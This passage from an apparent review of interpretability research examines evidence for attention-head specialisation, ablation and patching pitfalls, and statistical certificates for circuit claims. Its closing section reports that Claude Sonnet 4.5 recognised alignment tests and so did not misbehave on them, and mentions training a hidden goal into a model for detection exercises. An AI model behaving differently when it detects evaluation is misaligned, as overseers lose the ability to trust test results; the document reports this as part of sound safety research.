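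*Intrinsic Attention as Navigator* (2026) picked the eight heads in one layer that were best at finding the evidence needed to answer multi-step questions. It did this separately on two sets of questions and reports that the choice was consistent. Both sets test the same skill, so the result supports the idea that these heads have a role in that skill, but it doesn't show that they have no other role.

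*The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026) shows how a convincing label can be wrong. Balogh looked for heads in GPT-2 small that check whether a token has already appeared in the text, and found four candidates. One of them, head 0 in layer 3, made more false alarms as the number of different tokens grew. The increase closely fit ($R^2 = 0.99$) the formula for a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking membership.

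But texts with more different tokens had also been longer, so Balogh repeated the test with every text fixed at 200 tokens. The head now gave a false alarm on every new token, even when there were only five different tokens to remember, and so did ordinary heads chosen for comparison. This head was attending to all of the earlier text, so Balogh withdrew the label. The other three candidates passed, and two of them gave false alarms on at most 4% of new tokens, even with 180 different tokens in the text.

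### Several explanations that fit equally well

Even with stable labels and good controls, the data may support more than one account of what the heads do. An explanation is *identifiable* if the available data can single it out from its rivals. Prompts that contain only "keep … in" can't show whether head A serves one phrase or two, but adding prompts with "under" settles this. However, if two separate circuits both work, as in the toy network of Hadad and colleagues, more prompts won't show which one is *the* mechanism.

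Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied this in toy networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. According to a summary by Bayat Makou and colleagues, several circuits met the field's usual standards at the same time, and so did several interpretations of them.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found something similar in real language models. They kept the copying task the same and varied only how common the tokens were in the training text. They then used an automatic search to find circuits for each frequency level, 75 in all. The circuits for rare tokens were larger than the ones for common tokens and used different connections, as if the models had separate mechanisms for rare tokens.

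However, the circuits worked about equally well on tokens of any frequency. In the four larger models, the connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of a circuit's performance. When internal states from a run on rare tokens replaced those from a run on common tokens, the model gave the answer that belonged to the inserted state at least 95% of the time. Even repeated searches at the same frequency produced different circuits. The researchers call this "phantom specialization".

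They also checked that their tests could detect separate mechanisms where these exist. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and used ablation to confirm that the rules relied on different components. The same tests correctly found two mechanisms. This makes the negative result for rare words much more convincing, but the tests covered only connections between whole components, so they could have missed specialisation inside a head.

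Another check is to run the same method on an untrained network, whose heads have learned nothing. A method that finds specialised heads in a network with random weights would find them in any network. Balogh's membership heads pass this check, since an untrained copy of GPT-2 small had no such heads. The gender heads of Vig and colleagues also pass, because their pattern disappeared when the weights were random. Passing shows that training produced the pattern, but it doesn't show that a head has only one function, since a head with several would pass too.

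### Is the head an arbitrary unit?

Studying heads is easier to defend than the labels researchers give them. Every head has its own softmax, even when it shares its keys and values with other heads. If one head puts all its attention on the start of the text, the other heads in its layer can still attend to any part of it. Kadem and Zheng point out that this independence also lets researchers disable one head while the others in its layer keep working.

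Divisions within a head are less natural. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$W_V W_O = (W_V R)(R^{-1} W_O),$$

so we can scramble the dimensions of a head's values and unscramble them in the output matrix without changing what the model does. No individual dimension inside the head has a special status. The boundary between two heads does, because a separate softmax on each side generally prevents us from mixing them in this way.

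This makes the head a natural unit of computation, but not necessarily of function. Each neuron in a feedforward network is just as natural a unit of computation, because it applies its own nonlinear function, yet many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Beyond Components* (2025) argues that the meaningful unit is smaller than a head. It uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions ordered by strength, and reports that different directions within head 9.6 of one model have different functions. Superposition suggests that the right unit is sometimes larger than a head, or at least is spread across several.

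Heads in the same layer differ measurably in what they contribute. Tan and colleagues gave a model a long text with a fact to retrieve, and calculated how much each head raised the logit of the right answer. In each layer a few heads contributed a lot and many contributed almost nothing, although all had the same input. But this is only one task, and a head that contributes nothing to retrieval may contribute to other tasks.

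Tan and colleagues then used this difference to decide which heads would keep ordinary attention. The retrieval heads kept it, and the others were given linear attention, which takes less computation. With ordinary attention in only one head out of eight, the model performed as well on long texts as a design that kept it in one layer out of four. It would probably have performed badly if the retrieval scores had been meaningless. But the result doesn't require each head to have a single function, and the researchers trained the model further after the change, which gave all the heads a chance to adapt.

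### Where the evidence is good

Induction heads are the best evidence that heads specialise. The standard test uses random tokens, so a head can't score well by responding to a particular topic or phrase. Induction heads also form again when training is repeated, and Singh and colleagues isolated the parts of the mechanism in clamping experiments.

The role can be quite concentrated as well. He, Wang and colleagues measured how much each of Pythia-160M's 144 heads contributed to induction. Head 5.0 scored 4.00 and the next highest scored 0.89. They note that induction seems to sit mostly in single heads while other functions are spread out, and they don't know why. (Even here there are exceptions. One of their units, which handles induction for the word "you", is split almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7.)

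Some heads that look redundant do different jobs. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, and Kissane and colleagues suspected from the heads' features that head 5.1 needs a longer match than head 5.5. They found real passages in which a sequence of at least two tokens repeated, then changed a token so that only one still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the token that should come next fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. This is specialisation in the strong sense, though both heads would have had the same label under a standard induction test.

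*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that a few heads carry information about whether a verb should be singular or plural. The best head alone often accounts for more than half of the effect. None of the models had the same top three heads early in training as at the end, so the role persisted while at least some of the heads performing it changed.

Even an induction head's role can depend on heads in an earlier layer. Singh and colleagues found that the model that memorised labels had first solved the task by induction. When they put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the model, those versions still used induction, and their behaviour hardly changed except at the very beginning of training. The change of strategy had come from the first layer, whose heads gradually switched from attending to the previous token to attending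 to the current one.

The second-layer heads were therefore induction heads at one time and not at another, even though what they computed hardly changed, because their role depended on the first layer's output. Calling a head an induction head is a claim about both the head and its inputs.

### Grading the claim

Specialisation is a well-supported finding for some heads and some roles, including induction heads and the two membership heads in GPT-2 small that still rarely gave false alarms in the controlled test. In both cases, researchers ran tests that the heads could have failed. But the evidence that a head performs a role is much stronger than the evidence that it performs only that role. For example, when Balogh removed the membership heads, the model also got worse at processing tokens that had not appeared before.

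The claim that heads specialise is weak as a general premise. Most heads in GPT-2 small seem to have several jobs, and perhaps half of the units in Pythia-160M's attention layers are spread over more than one head. Both figures come from small models and depend on imperfect methods. But nobody has shown that a typical head in a large model has one job, so researchers who cite specialisation as their reason for looking at heads still have to demonstrate it for the behaviour in question. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) stress-tests such claims about roles.

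The question is open for social bias. In most of the studies, researchers selected heads using prompts about bias and learned little about what else those heads do. Where they did look, the heads had other uses. For example, Jahan found that removing the top gender heads made GPT-2 much worse at predicting ordinary text.

Stereotypes may also be a hard case, because a model learns many of them, each matters only occasionally, and they often share words. "Nurse", for example, has to be linked to gender, personality and pay. In the toy models, superposition appeared when many separate associations competed for the same few heads. If stereotypes are stored this way, removing a bias head would weaken some of them, leave others unchanged and damage unrelated abilities. The experiments of Yang and colleagues are consistent with this, since masking heads reduced one gender bias far more than another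 and eventually harmed the model's text prediction. But a few general-purpose heads that pass on stereotypes from elsewhere in the model would produce much the same results.

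## What does an experiment on a head establish?

Most of the evidence on bias heads comes from removing them, but other experiments can show more about a head's role. In June 2026 Philip Quirke, a researcher at the company Martian, published *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, which puts the same heads through four tests:

1. Necessity: removing the head damages the behaviour.
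2. Decodability: a simple classifier can read information about the task from the head's output.
3. Repair: after the removal, putting the head's own output back undoes the damage.
4. Transfer: moving the head's output into a different prompt carries the computation with it.

Quirke tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on five families of 25 simple questions each: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits (such as odd or even), dates, and clock times. Quirke ran the transfer test with its full set of controls on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and family. No head passed all four tests.

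### Removing the head

To choose heads, Quirke set each head's output to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. The best candidates were heads for which it fell much more on one family of questions than on any other. In Qwen, zeroing the top five heads for clock questions, such as what time it is three hours after two o'clock, lowered the log-probability by 1.875 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which divides the probability by about 6.5. For the next most affected family, the fall was 0.486 nats, a factor of 1.6.

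These heads clearly matter for clock questions. How much they matter is harder to say, because the measured effect depends on how the researcher removes them, and a programming mistake can make it meaningless. Huang found such a mistake in existing code, which was meant to remove a head by blanking a slice of the attention layer's output. By that point the output matrix has mixed all the heads together, so the slice doesn't belong to any one of them. On the word-copying task in GPT-2 small, the scores from this code had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057), and the two lists of the five highest-scoring heads had no heads in common.

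A mistake can also look like a finding of no effect. In an early run for *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, the code that masks heads had silently disconnected, and the results were indistinguishable from a real finding of no effect. After that, Alam checked before every run that masking changed the model's predictions.

Zero ablation removes a head's average output, while mean ablation keeps it, so the two can give different results. If a head adds nearly the same vector to every prompt and later layers rely on that vector, the head can look vital under zero ablation and useless under mean ablation. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives this reason for using mean ablation on a small model that continues number sequences. Replacing the outputs of the model's first-layer heads with their averages raised the squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002,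 so whatever those heads contribute hardly depends on the input.

Zero and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that removing the top five heads for school mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score by 40.6 with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, compared with about 6 for five random heads. But *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found that the versions of mean ablation that were practical to run often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It uses zero ablation instead, and treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are completely absent.

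Resampling ablation, a third method, replaces the head's output with its output on a different, randomly chosen input. This keeps the output realistic, but the result depends on which input is chosen.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale. They pair each prompt with a partner that calls for the opposite answer, such as a true statement and a false version of it. If a component's activation is $a$ on the prompt and $a'$ on the partner, with midpoint $m$, then setting it to the value $v$ amounts to a dose of

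$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the component its value from the partner prompt. If the activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, then $m = 2$. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 4/(−2), or −2, which pushes the component far past its value for "false". On the false statement the dose is 4/2, or +2, which strengthens the signal for "false". Zero ablation therefore makes the model lean towards "false" every time instead of removing this component's signal. Setting a gender head that worked like this to zero would tilt the model towards one gender rather than make it neutral. Setting the activation to its average, 2, would remove the signal on both statements, but in real data the average is rarely exactly halfway between the two values in each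 pair.

The measured effect of removing a head also depends on the measure of performance. GPT-2 small completed 99.5% of Huang's copying examples correctly and none of the arithmetic ones. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so it can't show whether removing a head made the model worse at arithmetic. When accuracy is near 100%, removing a head can sharply lower the model's confidence without changing its answers. Log-probabilities show the change in both cases.

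### When other components compensate

Removing a head can make it look less important than it is, because other parts of the model may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that removing one attention layer from a language model caused another layer to compensate, even though the model had not been trained with dropout, which might have taught it to cope with missing parts.

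Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They compared how much a head directly adds to the logit of the correct next token with how much that logit falls when the head's output is replaced. If the head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. This compensation varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so replacing the head's output improved the prediction.

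Part of this comes from normalisation. Just before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division magnifies everything that remains. If the correct token has a logit of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5, and the stream shrinks by about 2%, the remaining 9.5 grows to about 9.69. The logit then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but they warn that the figure is rough.

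Later components can also counteract a head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

Compensation by other heads can hide nearly all of a circuit's importance. When GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John, three heads do much of the copying of "Mary" to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing all three changes the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, when the lead was originally 2.57. Earlier researchers had identified eight backup heads that compensate for the loss. Removing these along with the original three does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects would suggest.

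To find such backups, Gong and colleagues remove each head twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the three main heads, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. A random backup head outranks a random non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the intact model. They also prove that a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant head can look identical until the main heads are removed.

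Ahmad and colleagues dispute that anything switches on. They changed the main components' signal by several different amounts and measured how later components responded. In 68 of 81 cases, across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the response was linear, with no threshold. Most of these components were already opposing the signal and opposed it less as it weakened. On the sentence about Mary and John, seven of the ten heads they could test behaved this way.

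A small effect from removing a head is the head's true net contribution if other components always offset its output proportionally, but it conceals an important head if a dormant one takes over. Ahmad and colleagues studied only two tasks, so both may happen. Compensation may also depend on the head's role, since Rushing and Nanda remark that induction and previous-token heads don't seem to be compensated for, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

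### Reading the output and putting it back

Quirke trained simple classifiers on the outputs of the selected heads, and they identified the family of a question with 76% to 93% accuracy. Classifiers trained on randomly chosen heads from the same layers did at least as well, so this accuracy is not good evidence that the selected heads handle those tasks. Every head in a layer reads from the same residual stream, so information about the question turns up in many places, including heads that have little to do with answering it.

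Information can also be easy to read and useless for changing the answer. Qwen's internal vectors clearly distinguished addition from subtraction inside problems of the form $(a \pm b) \times c$. Quirke added the direction that separates the two operations to the model's activations, in 32 attempts each way, and never got the answer that the other operation would have given. (In one of the two directions, the intervention hardly affected the model at all, so that half of the result is weaker.)

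The repair test shows when a head acts. After removing a head, Quirke restored its original output either only at the prompt tokens or only at the answer tokens. For the leading clock head in Qwen, restoring the output at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage, and restoring it at the answer tokens repaired 6%. For the leading arithmetic head, the figures were 2% and 100%. The clock head therefore acts while the model processes the prompt, and the arithmetic head acts while the model produces the answer.

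Restoring a head's output may repair the model's behaviour, but this doesn't show what the output contains, because putting back exactly what was removed should work whatever it was. The repair would work for a head that carried the operation "add", but also for a head that only marked where the question ended.

### Moving the output to another prompt

If the clock head carries "add", its output should still mean "add" in another question. Quirke recorded the head's output on an addition question and inserted it into a matched subtraction question. The log-probability of the addition question's answer rose by 1.209, more than tripling its probability.

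The rise of 1.209 is not evidence that the head carries addition. In the control, where the inserted output came from a question with the *same* operation as the target, the corresponding rise was 1.338. Answers that had the right format but made no sense as times also rose. The inserted output brought over a broad mixture of information about the other prompt, which could still include addition.

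The other heads that acted on the prompt also failed. A Llama head for digit questions repaired all the damage within its own prompt, but moving its output to another prompt changed the log-probability of the source answer by only 0.001. In Mistral, moving the outputs of five number-comparison heads changed the top answer in about 10% of prompts and cut the share of right answers from 73% to 65%. A control in which both prompts had the same answer but different questions cut that share from 73% to 60%.

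A failed transfer counts against a head only if the test could have succeeded, so Quirke looked for cases where a transfer should succeed. In Qwen, inserting a vector already known to represent a task raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open. The same vector never worked when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. The clock experiment resembles this harder case because its subtraction question states the operation. In a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, the method did override the stated operation, raising the success rate from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best control. But this happened in one of three training runs, and the other two formed no compact state to transfer.

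Neither control moved the output of an attention head in a large model against an explicit instruction, so the failures may reflect an insensitive test. The head transfers also lack confidence intervals. Quirke therefore claims only that passing the other three tests doesn't establish that a head carries an operation, and leaves open whether any head does.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* selected eight heads using prompts made of repeated symbols, then found that they also mattered for weighing reports written in English. Removing them lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. The same heads therefore matter in both settings, but this is a weaker result than transfer because the researchers did not move the heads' outputs from one setting to the other.

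### Patches that take a wrong turn

A successful patch can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a toy network that has three hidden units. With convenient numbers, an input $x$ gives

$$h_1 = x,\qquad h_2 = 0,\qquad h_3 = x,\qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3 .$$

The output is always $x$, which reaches the output through $h_3$. Nothing takes $h_1$ as input. The unit $h_2$ could affect the output but never does, because it is always zero.

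A researcher now runs the network on $x = 1$ and patches in information from a run on $x = 5$, but only along the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. Of these two units, only $h_1$ differs between the runs, by 4, and the patch splits that difference, adding 2 to each. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the input had been 5. The researcher would conclude that this direction carries the input, although the intact network doesn't use it for that.

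One can detect the problem by patching only the part of the direction that later layers read, which here is $h_2$. Since $h_2$ is zero in both runs, this patch changes nothing, which shows that the original patch worked by activating a dormant pathway. Ahmad and colleagues note that other researchers contest how this result applies to real models. The problem is mainly a concern for experiments that patch a single direction inside a vector. Replacing a head's whole output is safer in this respect, because replacing both $h_1$ and $h_2$ with their real values would have left the output at 1.

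### Testing a head for bias

Most bias-head studies have run only the removal test, and their results were mixed once researchers added controls. Compensation might explain some of the failures. For gender bias, though, some evidence suggests that heads act fairly independently. When Vig and colleagues patched the attention of all heads together, the result differed from the sum of the single-head effects by between 0.7% and 11.3% across their GPT-2 models. But that experiment didn't remove any heads, so removal could still cause more compensation.

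D'Souza ran the reading test and could detect stereotypes in the heads' outputs. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) offers weaker evidence. It scores heads in Qwen models by how much more they attend to a stereotyped word than to its opposite. High-scoring heads formed clusters, and step-by-step prompting didn't consistently make them less active, which is another problem for the dormancy hypothesis of Han and colleagues. *It's How You Ask* (2026) combines reading with patching and finds that information about gender-associated phrasing matters most in early layers. However, it tests whole layers rather than individual heads.

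Nobody seems to have run the repair test on bias heads, although it would take few resources. Researchers could mask the heads, then restore them only while the model reads the question or only while it answers. If restoring them only during the answer brought the bias back, the heads might just be helping the model commit to one of the two groups, the alternative that Alam's audit could not rule out.

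Two studies came close to a transfer test. Vig and colleagues transferred only the heads' attention patterns, not the information the heads copied. Islam and colleagues moved heads' outputs into new prompts in their experiment with the invented country. A useful control would be to repeat that experiment with outputs recorded for a second invented country that has no stereotype attached.

*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) describes a similar experiment on feedforward layers instead of attention heads. The researchers took the activation for the word "Male" and inserted it where OLMo-7B was processing the name of a disease. The model then described a male patient instead of a female one, and little else about the patient changed. But this worked only when the inserted activation was at least twice its normal strength, and it changed the patient's gender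 directly, not the model's association between the disease and women.

A transfer test for a bias head would have to separate those two things. In an example from Vig and colleagues, a GPT-2 model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1% of the time. To test a head that supposedly carries this stereotype, one could record its output at "nurse", insert it at "visitor" in "The visitor said that", and measure how far the odds shift towards "she". The same head's output from other sentences would serve as controls:

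| Source of the inserted output | What an equally large shift towards "she" would suggest |
|---|---|
| "The woman said that" | The head carries gender, whether or not a stereotype supplied it |
| "The clerk said that", if the model treats clerks as neutral | The head carries something about occupations in general |
| "The carpenter said that" | The shift doesn't depend on which gender the stereotype favours |

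Inserting the outputs of random heads from the same layers would show whether the chosen head is special at all.

The sentence about the woman would be the most demanding control, because an earlier layer may already have encoded "nurse" as "probably female".

The test would also need a case where the answer is known. Researchers could train a new token for an invented occupation that the text always associates with women, as Islam and colleagues did for a country, and check that the method detects the association. They should start with target sentences that leave the gender open, such as the one about the visitor. If the sentence already said "his", a failed transfer would mean little, because in Quirke's experiments even a vector known to work could not override an explicit instruction.

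## How do researchers work without the theory, and is that enough?

Every test described so far gives a result for one model, one set of heads and one sample of prompts. A theory of specialisation could predict that result. Without one, researchers have to work out from experiments how much of a result is due to chance, and whether it would hold for other heads, prompts or models.

### Repeating the random control

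Alam's ten random sets of heads per model gave widely varying results. Xu found in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) that the number of random sets a control needs depends on the model.

Xu looked for induction heads in several open models, scoring each head by how much more attention it gives to the token it should copy than it would if it spread its attention evenly. In three models with about a billion active parameters, removing the three or four heads that scored above 50 almost eliminated the models' ability to continue a repeated pair of random tokens. Xu compared each removal with a single random set of heads. An appendix adds eight more random sets, but they are matched to a larger selection, every head that scored above 10.

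| Model | Accuracy when intact | Original random set removed | Eight further random sets removed | Standard deviation of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 0.75% to 1.95% | 0.40 points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 3.85% to 15.60% | 3.49 points |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 0.65% to 28.30% | 8.20 points |

In OLMo 1B the spread is small, although the intact model scores only 1%. In Pythia 1B the spread is twice the intact accuracy. Removing one random set of heads from Pythia made the model about nine times as accurate, and removing another did nearly as much damage as removing the induction heads, which reduced accuracy to zero. Xu looked for a mechanism behind the improvement and couldn't find one.

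Xu recommends at least five random sets when the effect is large or goes in an unexpected direction, and considers one enough when the effect is small. But a single random set can't show whether it is typical. Five is also few for a statistical test. If the selected heads were no different from random ones, they would still do more damage than all $N$ random sets with probability $1/(N+1)$. That is 17% for five sets, 5% for 19 and 0.1% for 999.

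### Error bars for circuits

The prompts are a sample too. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the search for a circuit like a survey, which estimates an average for a whole population from the people who happened to answer. Here the population is every prompt of a certain kind, and the target is a component's average effect,

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}\big[S(e, x, x')\big],$$

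where $S(e,x,x')$ is the change in the output when component $e$ takes its value from prompt $x'$ while the model reads prompt $x$. Researchers estimate $\mu_e$ from a limited set of prompts and keep the components, or the connections between them, with the largest estimates.

In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With the faster approximation that many automatic searches use, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. When the standard deviation is half the mean, researchers can estimate the average effect to within about 5% from 100 prompts. That is precise enough if they only want averages, but a circuit search also applies a cut-off, and a connection near the cut-off can fall above it in one sample of prompts and below it in another.

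To see how much this matters, Méloux and colleagues built 100 new datasets by drawing prompts with replacement from the original one (the bootstrap). They ran the whole search on each dataset and compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits with ten connections each that share seven have an index of 7/13, or 0.54. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.561, so a typical pair overlapped about as much as this one. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

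The search settings also matter. In one task, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has to complete a date range with a year later than the first. Two versions of the search produced circuits with an overlap of only 0.086, even though both circuits disagreed with the full model at a similar rate, on about a fifth of the prompts. Méloux and colleagues point out that a single correct circuit could still exist, because some of this instability may be noise that better methods would remove.

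When repeated searches find different circuits, those circuits may all work. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that different circuits for copying implemented the same computation. They suggest repeating the search and keeping only the connections that most runs select. They also warn about a common shortcut in testing circuits, which is to keep every outgoing connection of a selected component instead of only the connections the search found. The shortcut raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

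Once researchers have a circuit, they can test it against stated criteria. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns three of these into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit alone and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other.
- **Independence.** After researchers remove the circuit, how well the rest of the model performs should have no statistical relationship to how well the full model performs.
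- **Minimality.** Every connection should matter, so the test compares each one with connections that the researchers added to inflate the circuit.

Bayat Makou and colleagues note that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are both sufficient and necessary.

Ordinary error bars are valid only if researchers fix the sample size in advance, but researchers often check results as they come in and stop when the results look convincing. If they run a standard 5% test at five evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) replaces these error bars with wider ones that remain valid however often researchers check, even if they choose later prompts in response to earlier results.

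### Models with a known answer

A method can give stable results that are wrong every time, so researchers test it on a model whose mechanism they already know. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with their small transformers that follow one of two rules. They also calculated how small a difference their main test could detect. In the copying experiment, the test had an 80% chance of detecting that a circuit was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points more accurate on the kind of token it came from. Their failure to find specialisation therefore rules out all but small differences of this kind.

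In a small enough network, researchers can find which units carry the answer by testing every possible set. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far was odd. Each network had six hidden units, so there were 64 sets to test. All 30 networks were perfectly accurate, but the smallest set that carried the answer more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

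They also ran a similar test on GPT-2 small with the sentence about Mary and John, trying all 16,384 subsets of its 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. GPT-2 small needed three heads. Five models with the same architecture, which another group had trained from different random seeds, needed two each. Researchers can use exact answers like these to count how often a statistical method is wrong.

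Researchers can also plant the answer, as Islam and colleagues did with their invented country. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from late 2025, describes an exercise in which some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to find it without being told what it was. But a model may store a planted behaviour differently from one it learned gradually from ordinary text. The essay also warns that constructed models may have quirks that don't generalise.

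### The price of a claim about a mechanism

He and colleagues give the most complete account of how far experiments can go without a theory of specialisation. They ask which claims about a mechanism an experiment can establish and how many trials this takes.

A *certificate* is a rule for deciding when to stop an experiment and declare a claim true, such as the claim that a certain set of three heads carries the answer on more than 90% of prompts. If the claim is false, the probability of declaring it true is at most $\alpha$, the certificate's error level.

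Many other mechanisms would make the claim false. Some would produce very different data from the real network, and others would produce nearly the same data. The difficulty of the experiment depends on the false mechanism that is hardest to tell apart from the real one. He and colleagues measure this with the information distance

$$D^* = \max_{w}\; \inf_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(P^a_{\theta}\,\|\,P^a_{\theta'}\right).$$

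Here $\theta$ is the real mechanism, $\theta'$ ranges over the mechanisms that would falsify the claim, and $a$ ranges over the interventions the researcher can make. $P^a_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the outcomes of intervention $a$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average evidence that one trial provides for $\theta$ over $\theta'$. The infimum corresponds to the rival that is hardest to rule out, and the maximum to the best way to divide the trials among the interventions, where $w_a$ is the share given to $a$.

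If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials will do, because some false mechanisms look just like the real one, or come arbitrarily close. If $D^*$ is positive, a certificate that is sure to confirm the claim eventually needs an average of at least

$$N = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

interventions. For $\alpha = 0.05$, the numerator is $\ln 20$, or about 3. A distance of 0.01 therefore requires about 300 interventions, and a distance of 0.0001 about 30,000. He and colleagues also prove that a well-designed experiment comes close to this minimum as $\alpha$ shrinks, even if the researcher knows nothing about the mechanism beforehand.

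The distance is easy to calculate when each trial either succeeds or fails. If the true success rate is $p$ and the claim is that it exceeds $\tau$, then

$$D^* = p\ln\frac{p}{\tau} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\tau}.$$

Suppose that $\tau$ is 90%. If the heads really succeed on 95% of prompts, $D^*$ is 0.0167 and the minimum is about 180 interventions. If they succeed on 91%, $D^*$ is 0.00057 and the minimum is about 5,200. Making the gap to the threshold five times smaller therefore makes the minimum about 29 times larger. Close to the threshold, the minimum grows with the inverse square of the gap.

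The same calculation applies to bias. If masking some heads lowered a model's true rate of unfair answers to 36%, even an ideal certificate would need about 80 questions on average, the size of Alam's test set, to show that fewer than half of the answers are unfair.

Researchers can get a distance of zero when they can't observe or change the right part of the model. He and colleagues built two networks, one with a loop and one a simple chain, that give the same output probabilities for every input at a certain delay, so no experiment that only sets the input and reads the output at that delay can tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit as well distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Completely dormant backup heads, which Gong and colleagues studied, pose the same problem for experiments that remove one head at a time.

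How much testing a claim needs also depends on its logical form. Researchers can show that three heads are enough by finding one set of three that works, but to show that no smaller set works, they have to rule out every head on its own and every pair. In the models that He and colleagues tested, this took about 1,000 interventions for single heads and between 100,000 and 300,000 for pairs.

### What happened in the audits

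Researchers usually estimate how well a set of heads works from a batch of prompts and compare the estimate with the threshold. He and colleagues tested this method on the GPT-2 models, where they knew the exact answers. With 100 prompts, the method accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, it still accepted 16%. These errors come from random sampling. Heads that succeed on 89.5% of all prompts, just below a 90% threshold, will succeed on at least 91 of 100 random ones more than a third of the time. The certificates accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 attempts.

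They then turned to seven chat models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, where nobody already knew which heads mattered. The tasks were name completion, recalling capitals and answering multiple-choice questions. For each combination of model and task, the researchers searched for small sets of heads and ran a pilot study to estimate how well those sets worked. Before the real test, they wrote down each claim, the sets that might satisfy it and how much testing they expected the certificate to need. The real test used a fresh pair of prompts for every intervention.

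Registering a claim in advance prevents researchers from changing the threshold or the selection of heads after seeing the result. Of the 224 claims they registered, they tested 223 and certified 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range 89% of the time, compared with the 80% they had aimed for. Every certified set of heads also passed a final check on new prompts.

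The success rate of 220 out of 223 is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers registered a claim only if its best set of heads had already beaten the threshold in the pilot study, which typically used 4,000 pairs of prompts. They expected nearly all of the claims to be true. Their ability to predict the costs is more impressive.

These certificates guard against bad luck in sampling prompts. They don't show that the heads do nothing else, or that the same heads would work on sentences unlike those in the test. They also don't fix a misleading outcome measure, so researchers could correctly certify that masking some heads reduces "unfair" answers even if masking only makes the model refuse more often.

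This theory of evidence gives the number of trials needed to show that two heads carry an answer. That number would be the same whatever led training to put the answer there, so the theory doesn't explain why heads specialise. In their own comparison of ten training runs, He and colleagues could measure how many heads each run used but not explain why the numbers differed.

### Useful results or understanding?

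Researchers disagree about whether good evidence about particular models is enough. In a late-2025 essay, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains that it stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks because it was disappointed by the progress of such work, including its own. One obstacle it lists is that models compensate for ablations, which makes it hard to get clean information from these experiments.

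The team now judges research by *proxy tasks*, objective tests on current models that track progress towards a larger goal. In the team's main example, Anthropic found before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model never misbehaved on the company's existing alignment tests, because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to calculate a direction associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction from the model's internal activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Their limited understanding of how the model recognised tests was enough to make the tests informative again.

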